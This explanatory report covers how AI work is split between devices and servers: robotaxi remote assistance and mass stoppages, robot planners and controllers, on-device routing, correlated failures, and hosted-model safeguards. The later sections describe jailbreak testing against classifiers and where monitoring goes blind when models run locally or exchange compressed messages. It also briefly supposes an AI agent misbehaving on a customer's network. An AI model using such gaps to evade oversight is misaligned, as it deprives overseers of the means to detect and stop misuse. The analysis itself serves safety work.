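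Each company also assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But after a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection contributed, but presents no evidence that it did. The case points to a more basic weakness in the design, which is that the on-board system is less able to check an answer about what a scene means, because it requests help when it is unsure of the meaning itself. It can more easily reject a path that would hit a cyclist, since its sensors detect the cyclist.

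### Robots with a slow planner and a fast controller

A robot tidying a kitchen decides what to do next every few seconds or minutes, but it has to adjust its grip many times a second. Developers therefore often divide the work between a large, slow model that plans and a smaller, faster one that controls the movements. The planning model can run on a server because it can tolerate a network delay that would be too long for the control model.

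Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family, introduced on 30 July 2026, has a separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which can keep track of tasks that last for minutes, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). ER 2 runs in the cloud and produces only text and calls to other software (*Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture*, 2026), so another model has to convert its plans into joint movements. Google uses *vision-language-action* models for this, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. One of them, On-Device 2, runs on the robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes it as the company's most efficient vision-language-action model, for robots that have to work without network delay or an internet connection. It can adapt to a new type of robot with fewer than 200 examples.

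A server can take part in fast control if each reply covers several steps. Google DeepMind's March 2025 report on the first Gemini Robotics model describes a large network in the cloud that replied in under 160 milliseconds and a small decoder on the robot. Together they took about 250 milliseconds to turn an image into movements. The robot could still carry out 50 commands a second because each reply contained a short sequence of them. At 20 milliseconds per command, the sequence has to contain at least 13 commands to last until the next reply.

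The drawback is that the robot acts on old information. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, and an object that slips may be on the floor before the model's next correction. When Google moved the whole model onto the robot later in 2025, the cycle still took 250 milliseconds, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*. If both figures are right, the robot no longer needed the network but reacted no faster.

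Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The version Google describes as optimised for local use is still On-Device 2, a separate and more efficient model. Google tested 2.5 on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box. It reports that 2.5 succeeded 30 to 100 percent more often than an earlier baseline, depending on the task, and worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

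Version 2.5 has also worked with an ER planner on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The planner tracked the overall workflow while 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line, so the result shows the division of labour works but not whether it is fast enough for a factory.

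Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, runs both layers on the robot. Its Helix system, announced in February 2025, has a planner with 7 billion parameters that updates its interpretation of the scene 7 to 9 times a second, and a controller with 80 million parameters that issues commands 200 times a second. The controller therefore issues 22 to 29 commands for each update from the planner. Figure builds this time lag into the training data so that the controller learns to work with slightly outdated guidance. In January 2026 Figure added a third layer, which keeps the robot balanced and runs 1,000 times a second.

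Helix shows that a planner of moderate size can run on the robot. A company might still put the planner on a server to use a model too large for the robot, or to update the planner for all its robots at once. The robot then needs some safe behaviour when no plan arrives.

### Can a language model drive the robot directly?

General-purpose language models have recently become good enough to control robots in tests, although they were not built to do so. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that such models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a trained controller.

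Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) describes a harder test. Each language model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and fitting a part onto a cart. The model first had five practice episodes for each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

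OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package. Handling household objects was much harder. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

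The score measures how much of each task the model completed. Artificial Analysis reports time and cost separately, so a slow success earns as many points as a fast one. For example, the dishwasher task counts as a success when the dish rests in the rack and the robot's hands are away from it. The results show which tasks a language model can work out how to do, but a high score doesn't show that it could react fast enough to catch a falling plate.

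The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that in one set of trials in RoboColiseum, another simulated test, the models' control system made an average of 16.7 planning decisions in 32.5 minutes. That is almost two minutes per decision, including the time for the movements. In two minutes, a controller running 50 times a second takes 6,000 steps. When the testers removed feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, the average time rose to 58 minutes because the model needed about twice as many decisions.

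*Robot-Use Agents* notes that slow reasoning and limited internet speed both contribute to the wait between commands. Moving the model onto the robot would remove only the network delay, and the models in these tests are far too large to run there.

Success rates have risen very fast. In the October RoboColiseum test, four leading language models beat specialised controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but none matched the best specialised controller at general manipulation. By late November, language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated system, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground optimistically projects that, if the recent pace continues, the best system will within a year complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark for about $12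 each, though it would still take minutes per task.

A language model on a server can avoid much of the delay by doing its reasoning in advance. In the humanoid test, it can write a program for a movement during practice, and the robot's computer can later run that program at full speed to make the decisions that cannot wait for the server.

### Routing on phones and computers

On a phone or a personal computer, a delay of a few seconds rarely causes harm, so cost, privacy and quality usually matter more than speed. The most common way to divide the work is *routing*, in which a small local model answers the requests it can handle and passes the rest to a larger model on a server.

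A router can choose before either model starts, based on the request, or it can let the local model try first and pass on the failures. Trying first takes longer than it may seem:

*average wait = local time + share passed on × server time*

If a phone takes 6 seconds to answer a request, a server takes 3, and the phone passes on a fifth of its requests, the average wait is 6.6 seconds. The requests it passes on take 9 seconds each. Sending every request straight to the server would take less than half the average wait. On current phones, routing therefore improves privacy and lowers costs more often than it saves time.

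If the router sends an easy request to the server, it wastes money and may expose private data. If it keeps a hard request on the device, the user gets a poor answer. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models can correctly answer 88.7 percent of single-turn chat and reasoning questions. The potential savings are large, but the router has to identify the remaining 11.3 percent, and a small model's wrong answers often come with no sign of uncertainty.

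*Intelligence per Watt* also measured efficiency, defined as accuracy divided by the hardware's power draw. Better models and chips made local AI 5.3 times as efficient between 2023 and 2025, but data-centre hardware was still about 1.5 times as efficient as local chips. Running a model at home therefore saves energy mainly when the local model is much smaller than the one it replaces.

A more elaborate method splits a single task between the two models. In *Minions* (2025), the local model has a long document, such as a set of financial reports, and the cloud model breaks a question about it into simple subtasks. The local model runs these on short sections of the document, and the cloud model combines the results. This kind of collaboration reduced cloud costs by a factor of 5 to 26 because the cloud model never has to read the whole document. The version with subtasks kept 97.9 percent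 of the cloud model's accuracy, compared with 87 percent for a simpler version in which the two models exchange messages about the document.

### OpenJarvis and the cost of going local

OpenJarvis, a system from Stanford University, uses a cloud model to help set up the assistant, which then answers every request on the user's own machine. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) first tested the effect of simply replacing the cloud model in OpenClaw, a popular open assistant, with a local one. They used two sets of assistant tasks, one of which, GAIA, requires harder reasoning than the other.

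| Setup | PinchBench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 in the cloud | 96.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenClaw with Qwen3.5-9B on the device | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| OpenJarvis with Qwen3.5-9B on the device | 88.4% | 41.5% |

The same 9-billion-parameter model did much better in OpenJarvis because the surrounding software suited it. Besides the model, an assistant has prompts, tool descriptions, a memory and settings for running the model, and developers usually adjust all of these for one cloud model. OpenJarvis lets developers edit each part separately. Changing only the prompts recovered about 5 percentage points.

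In each round of tuning, a cloud model reads records of the local assistant's failures, groups them by cause and proposes changes. The software tests each change on examples it has held back, and keeps the change only if the targeted type of failure becomes less common and no other type gets worse by more than 1 percentage point. After tuning, the best setup with the 9-billion-parameter model scored 100 percent on PinchBench and 83 percent on a programming test. However, the held-back examples resemble the tasks in the final tests, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of work.

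In their main comparison, Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a much larger local model, Qwen3.5-122B, which would not fit on an ordinary laptop. Even without the tuning loop, it averaged 80.3 percent across eight sets of tasks, compared with 83.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also completed multi-step tasks about four times as fast as the cloud models, although the cloud can be faster for a single short prompt. The results come from one machine and five runs per setup, and another AI model graded many of the answers.

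Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.009 per query, and the local model cost about 800 times less. This comparison covers only the provider's per-query fees, not the computer or the electricity, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues account for separately. At 100 queries a day, the cloud fees would come to about $330 a year, so a $3,000 computer bought for this purpose would take nine years to pay for itself. The saving is much more attractive for someone who already owns a suitable computer or uses an assistant far more.

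OpenJarvis also claims that cloud assistants use orders of magnitude more energy per token than local ones, but this comparison has a similar limit. Data-centre chips are more efficient than local hardware, so a gap that large must come largely from comparing big models with small ones. OpenJarvis also measures energy use directly on local hardware but has to estimate it for cloud models.

### What the server can observe

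In any of these designs, the server has only the data that the device sends, so the people who oversee the system may have a detailed record of some decisions and none of others.

Waymo logs and audits every exchange between a car and a remote agent, and Tesla logs every remote action. These records cover the moments when the on-board system requested help. If the system misreads a scene without registering uncertainty, it sends no request, and an agent who only responds to requests will not notice the error. An investigator then has to rely on the car's own records.

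The form of the messages also matters. ER 2 produces text and software calls, which a person can read afterwards to find out what the planner intended. In Helix, the planner passes the controller a list of numbers that has no direct translation into words. *Minions* suggests that local and cloud models could save time and data by exchanging compressed numbers of this kind. That would make the exchange much harder to audit.

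For robots, the split between device and server can also determine where dangerous instructions are checked. Google tested its models on hundreds of prompts that disguise a harmful command as a normal request. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5 percent of them, while ER 2 resisted 82 percent. A robot that relies on a large server model to screen its instructions loses that protection whenever it works offline.

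A router on a phone or computer usually chooses which requests to send to the cloud by their difficulty. A harmful request may be easy enough for the local model to answer, in which case the provider of the cloud model never learns of it. With *Minions*, the provider receives the question and extracts from the document, which may not reveal what the user is working on. With OpenJarvis, the provider receives selected records during tuning and nothing once the assistant is in use, so it cannot detect misuse.

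Designers can reduce these gaps because monitoring can tolerate more delay than control. A car has to brake within a fraction of a second, but a record of why it braked can reach the operator minutes later, and a robot can upload its logs overnight. A command to stop, however, has to reach the machine in time to limit the harm.

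## What happens when the connection or the central service fails?

A robotaxi that carries its driving model on board can still brake when its connection drops, but it needs the operator's central service to send it passengers, answer its requests for remote assistance and dispatch a crew when something breaks. Within four months, this dependence left many robotaxis stopped in traffic in two cities. In San Francisco, too many cars requested help at once. Chinese reports blame the Wuhan stoppage on a lost connection to the cloud, though neither Baidu nor the authorities had confirmed this by early September 2026.

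### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, an outage at the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They sometimes also request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. The company then paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

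The total amount of work was too small to explain the delay. If Waymo had about 70 agents on duty, as it did two months later, they could have given every one of the 7,000 crossings a 30-second check in about 50 minutes. The requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer than usual or reached only some of the agents.

Queues grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they clear 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute for ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting at the end, and the last will wait another five minutes. The waiting cars also block others, which may then request help too.

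Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, suspected something like this before Waymo published its explanation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that companies across the industry have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle, and warns that this can cause spiralling delays. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the software treats each car as a separate case. Smith also suggested that the power cut might have disabled wireless communications, or that the cars might have rejected all the advice they received, but Waymo's account mentions neither possibility.

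The cars could evidently handle most of the junctions by themselves. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. With a larger fleet and a larger outage, the requests became a bottleneck. Waymo then updated the whole fleet to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but a car presumably still needs a connection to learn about a power cut.

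### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, and Wuhan is its largest fully driverless site in China. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, police there began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Between 80 and 100 cars had stopped on the second and third ring roads and other main routes, and several drivers behind them crashed into them, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists the number as 100 or more. Police reported no injuries.

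Passengers had very different experiences getting help. One passenger's car jerked as it set off, turned a corner and then stopped, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The screen showed instructions to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and a notice that staff would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. Another passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police came to help. A third pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up, and the passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times to get an answer, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

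The usual explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, triggering a safety routine that stopped them where they were. 凤凰网 presents this as the root cause but names no source for it. The police cited only a suspected system failure. On 2 April Wuhan's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings. FintecDaily reported that, as of 5 September, Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor its fixes.

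The cloud explanation is plausible. When so many cars stop on different roads on the same evening, they probably have a fault in common, and the agent who answered the SOS call blamed the network. But the passenger reached that agent from inside the stopped car, so the car seems to have had some working connection by then. A server fault, a bad command, or a software error common to all the cars could explain why they stopped despite a working connection.

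Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan the day after the failure, and Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxi authorisations were in force again. By 3 August, after a four-month closure, people could hail Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily found that the restart was partial, with users completing rides in one district, while in another the app accepted orders but often no car came.

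### Why a stopped car is not always safe

A car that responds to a fault by stopping in a moving lane becomes an obstacle, though people in the industry defended the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety measure. If the vehicle ahead of a driver travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) swerves to reveal a stationary robotaxi 40 metres away, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds covers 30 metres before braking. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, over the remaining 10 metres reduces the speed only to √(400 − 2 × 7 × 10) ≈ 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h, at impact. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, or leave its passengers with no safe way to walk off an elevated road.

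The *minimal risk condition* therefore has to cover where the car stops as well as its speed. Engineers distinguish this condition, in which the car ends up, from the manoeuvre it carries out when it cannot continue. How strict the requirement should be depends partly on who is in the car. A *Level 3* system drives the car but can ask a person in the driver's seat to take over. A *Level 4* system, such as a robotaxi's, has to cope without such a person, within the conditions it is designed for.

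Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, needs a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car pauses in an active lane while it waits for remote assistance, in a way a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in Level 3. This would be awkward for a robotaxi company, because a Level 3 car needs someone in the driver's seat.

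The best response depends on what has failed.

| What has failed | What the car can still do | Usually the least risky response |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer or most sensors | Brake, and perhaps steer with a backup system | Stop soon, in the lane if there is no alternative |
| Connection to the operator | Drive normally | Finish the trip or park off the road |
| Remote staff, because of overload | Drive normally, but without advice | Follow the ordinary traffic rule, or pull over before the junction |

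If the reports about Wuhan are right, the cars acted as though they could no longer drive when they lost their connection. Aurora's driverless trucks pull off the freeway when nobody answers a request for help.

There is still a case for stopping a car soon after its connection fails, because the operator can no longer monitor it or order it to stop, and may not know whether the lost connection is a symptom of something worse, such as an attack. One compromise is to let a disconnected car drive for a limited time, such as ten minutes, before it has to park. Shorter outages will then not stop any cars, but an operator that wants to halt the whole fleet may have to wait up to ten minutes for the disconnected cars to park.

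Some machines cannot stop safely just by shutting off. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto someone. A robot that gets its plans from a server has to have enough software on board to put down what it is holding and move into a stable position when no new plan arrives.

### China's mandatory standard

China has written a stricter version of the minimal risk condition into a national standard. The industry ministry's *Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (GB 44721-2026) received final approval on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, except automated parking systems, and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. Manufacturers cannot produce,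 sell or import vehicles that do not comply.

Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told the state news agency Xinhua that a Level 3 car should stop at the side of the road, where it does not obstruct traffic (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). A Level 4 car should move to a safe area that does not obstruct traffic and stop there, which Sun describes as the higher requirement. The Wuhan cars that stopped on ring roads would not have met either aim.

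The rule most relevant to a lost connection comes from the draft that the ministry published in June. According to 凤凰网's paraphrase, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must use its local system to carry out a reasonable control strategy and may not pass the problem to remote assistance. Ian (2026), in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, writes more briefly that a Level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance to perform the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and watching the road. Both are journalists' summaries of a draft, so neither gives the binding wording. The final text is now public, and TechNode notes that it also covers remote assistance.

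The idea probably predates the Wuhan failure. Public comments on an earlier, 62-page draft closed on 13 April, less than two weeks after the cars stopped. That draft already limited remote staff to helping with collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis based on an AI translation. The draft would also have required manufacturers to monitor the communications link.

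The standard's effect will depend on the officials who apply it. Sidley criticised the earlier draft for using words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" without defining them, and for covering Level 4 systems much more briefly than Level 3. The June paraphrase also requires only that the car's strategy be "reasonable". One company could argue that a slow stop in the right-hand lane is reasonable, while another might design its cars to finish the trip. Chinese authorities must approve a new model before it can be sold, so they can reject the weaker design, but they may find little in the text to measure it against.

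A more useful test may be the standard's general requirement that a system be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. Such a driver does not stop on a ring road because their phone has lost signal, or call an office before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out.

The standard will take time to reach cars already on the road. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan eleven months before the standard takes effect. Under the June draft, models that regulators had already approved would have until the thirteenth month after it takes effect, or about July 2028, to comply.

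Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required companies that test or demonstrate driverless vehicles in the city to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide compiled partly with AI. Companies must also have one remote safety officer for each vehicle, or at least one for every three if the authorities agree. Waymo had one agent for every 43 cars. Shanghai's ratio gives much more protection against a surge in requests, but it also removes much of the labour savings that make robotaxis attractive. A company whose crews can easily reach one stopped car within 15 minutes may still be unable to do so if a hundred stop at once.

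### Why shared failures are different

Companies often state reliability as a percentage of time, but this doesn't show whether machines fail separately or together. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, each out of action 0.1 percent of the time.

If 1,000 machines fail independently, each for 0.1 percent of the time, the average number out of action at any moment is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If they all depend on one service that is down for 0.1 percent of the time, the average is still one, but all 1,000 stop together, for a total of 0.001 × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 hours a year.

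| | Independent failures | One shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of machines down | 1 | 1 |
| Machine-hours lost per year | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Time per year with ten or more machines down | About 3 seconds | About 8.8 hours |

These are *correlated failures*, and they do more damage than the same number of separate ones because a company usually has only enough staff for an ordinary day. Suppose it has ten recovery crews that each need half an hour per car. Independent failures rarely keep more than a few crews busy. If 1,000 cars need a crew after a shared failure, the crews need 50 hours to reach them all, even if the server comes back after ten minutes. Stopped cars also block the roads the crews use.

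Moving the reasoning onto the machines reduces the problem only as far as it removes causes of failure that the machines share. Reliability engineers sometimes use a *beta factor*, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. If it is 5 percent in this example, the whole fleet still stops for about 26 minutes a year. The company can't control some shared causes, such as a power cut, a storm or a fault in the mobile network that every car uses.

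### When an AI provider goes down

Large AI services have had the same kind of failure. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API were unreliable for more than ten hours. According to OpenAI, a routine operating-system update made many of its servers lose their network connection. At the worst point, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and 25 percent of API requests failed because there were too few working servers to run the models.

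For someone drafting an email, an outage is an inconvenience, and a phone with its own small model may still write the draft. The effect is worse when a business has built a process around the API. An assistant that makes 100 calls in sequence would almost never finish if a quarter of them failed, unless its software retried the failed calls. But automatic retries add to the load on the remaining servers. Developers therefore usually lengthen the wait before each successive retry, which protects the service but slows the task.

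A second provider is a useful backup only if it doesn't depend on the same outside service as the first. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web, disrupted both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Cloudflare said most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. A customer who had planned to switch from one chatbot to the other could have lost access to both, even though the companies run different models on different servers.

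The cause of that outage is also relevant to devices, because machines in many different places failed after Cloudflare sent them all the same file. A change Cloudflare made to a database's permissions had doubled the size of the file, which the machines used to recognise bots. The larger file exceeded a limit in their software and made it crash.

### Updates that break every device

The best-known example of a faulty shared update came from the security company CrowdStrike, though it involved neither a language model nor a central server failure. CrowdStrike's program runs on customers' computers and looks for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent these programs a small file of new detection rules. The new rules used 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read data that was not there. Because the program ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed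 the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and many crashed again every time they restarted. These often could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems at the same time, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. The computers did their processing locally, but this did not protect them, because a single company could change the software on all of them within minutes.

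Phones, cars and robots with AI on board have the same weakness if their maker can update them all at once. An AI model adds another, because a faulty model can keep running while it makes mistakes. Two cars with identical weights are likely to misread the same unusual scene in the same way. If a new version misjudges a certain kind of roadworks, every car that meets those roadworks may do so too, and the cars will report that they are working normally. The San Francisco backlog was partly a failure of this kind. Each car decided for itself whether to ask for confirmation, but they all had the same cautious policy and met the same unlit traffic lights.

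Companies can limit the damage by releasing an update to a few machines first. Suppose a new version has a fault that shows up in 2 percent of cars on any given day. If the company tries it on ten cars, the chance that at least one shows the fault is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, after one day and about 76 percent after a week. A longer or larger trial catches more faults, but the rest of the fleet has to wait for the update, which is dangerous if it corrects a serious error.

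Such a trial would probably not have revealed the problem in San Francisco, because ten cars that occasionally request confirmation from a person cause no delay on an ordinary day. The fault appears only when hundreds of cars send requests at once. To find it, a company has to simulate a citywide power cut or cut off its own remote staff in an exercise. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overloaded remote assistants and overloaded recovery crews. They want local officials to take part, because a city's police and firefighters have to deal with the stopped cars first.

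## What can a provider see and stop when the model runs on its own servers?

After CrowdStrike's faulty update, many computers could not stay on long enough to receive the fix. Providers of hosted AI models have more control, because the model runs on their servers and every request passes through those servers. The table lists the providers' main safeguards, roughly in the order they apply to a request, and the parts of oversight each one supports.

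| Safeguard | What the provider does | Part of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | Decides who may use the model and with which restrictions | Tracing, enforcing |
| Classifiers | Screens requests and answers while the model is in use | Seeing, stopping |
| Logs | Keeps a record for a set time | Seeing, tracing |
| Review across accounts | Looks for patterns that no single request reveals | Seeing, tracing |
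| Bans | Closes the accounts of people who break the rules | Stopping, enforcing |
| Withdrawal or replacement | Turns the model off, or changes it, for everyone | Stopping, correcting |

Providers can enforce only their own rules, not the law.

### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it through a verification programme for either cyber defence or the life sciences. This lets Anthropic consider who is asking as well as what they ask, which matters because a request to find a flaw in a bank's software could come from the bank or from a thief.

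Anthropic widened access in stages. In April 2026 it gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, together with a restricted Mythos 5. With the next version, it let Fable users search for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of organisations in the United States.

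Anthropic knows much less about its ordinary users than about the organisations it has vetted. It reports that companies trying to copy advanced models by *distillation*, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, often use thousands of fake accounts. Vetted customers can also lose control of their accounts, and some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved login credentials stolen from businesses. An investigator can start with the account that sent a request, but the account does not prove who typed it.

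### Classifiers and their errors

Fable's most visible safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can prevent the main model from answering. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If one flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too broad to release the model sooner, and most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to Opus.

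Because the classifiers are separate from the model's weights, Anthropic can change the classifiers without retraining the model, and can serve the same model to different customers with different restrictions. For the same reason, the classifiers would give no protection if someone stole the weights and ran them elsewhere.

Anthropic tested the classifiers against *jailbreaks*, inputs that get around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Outside testers who were offered a reward found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside organisation sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, this second test used only single requests, while a real attacker can hold a long conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute,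 a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually. It aims to make the search so slow and expensive that it can catch the attacker first, which requires monitoring as well as classifiers.

Anthropic's announcements give less detail about false alarms. The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 intervene about 60 percent less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than those on Fable 5. Part of this drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable users look for vulnerabilities. The biology safeguards flag harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85 percent less often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they still bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Neither percentage shows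 how many harmless requests the classifiers still flag, or how many harmful ones they miss.

An earlier Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), measured both kinds of error. In a test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts on an older Claude model, classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. On a sample of real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. However, the classifiers made the model almost a quarter more expensive to run.

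Even with error rates this low, most flags are false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 4,000 harmless ones.

*share of flags that are correct = 95 ÷ (95 + 4,000) ≈ 2.3 percent*

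If the provider banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would ban about 42 innocent users for every guilty one. Passing a flagged request to a weaker model makes more sense, because an innocent user loses little. The provider needs more evidence before it bans anyone, and that evidence usually comes from its logs.

### Logs and patterns across accounts

A classifier that examines one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project whose separate steps look ordinary. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. To find such misuse, a provider has to store data long enough to compare activity across those sessions and accounts.

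When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including requests that arrive through other companies' clouds. The change mattered most to businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans. It promised not to train models on the retained business data and to log every time an employee views it. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found the policy difficult to accept because stored logs put privacy at risk.

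Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, these customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The systems send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

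This arrangement should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's credentials, or an AI agent that misbehaves on the bank's network, because the bank wants to stop both. It is much weaker if the customer is breaking the rules, because the warning then goes to the wrongdoer. Anthropic does not explain whether its systems can connect suspicious activity at two customers when each holds its own logs.

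Anthropic planned to introduce the new system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, so for those customers Anthropic lacks the stored records it considers necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

A provider cannot see what a user does with another company's model. If someone divides a harmful project between two providers, each may see only a half that looks harmless. Providers could share information, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly. Ball proposes that a government or private body act as an intermediary. That body would have to match suspicious accounts across companies without collecting everyone's conversations in one place, where they would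 attract thieves.

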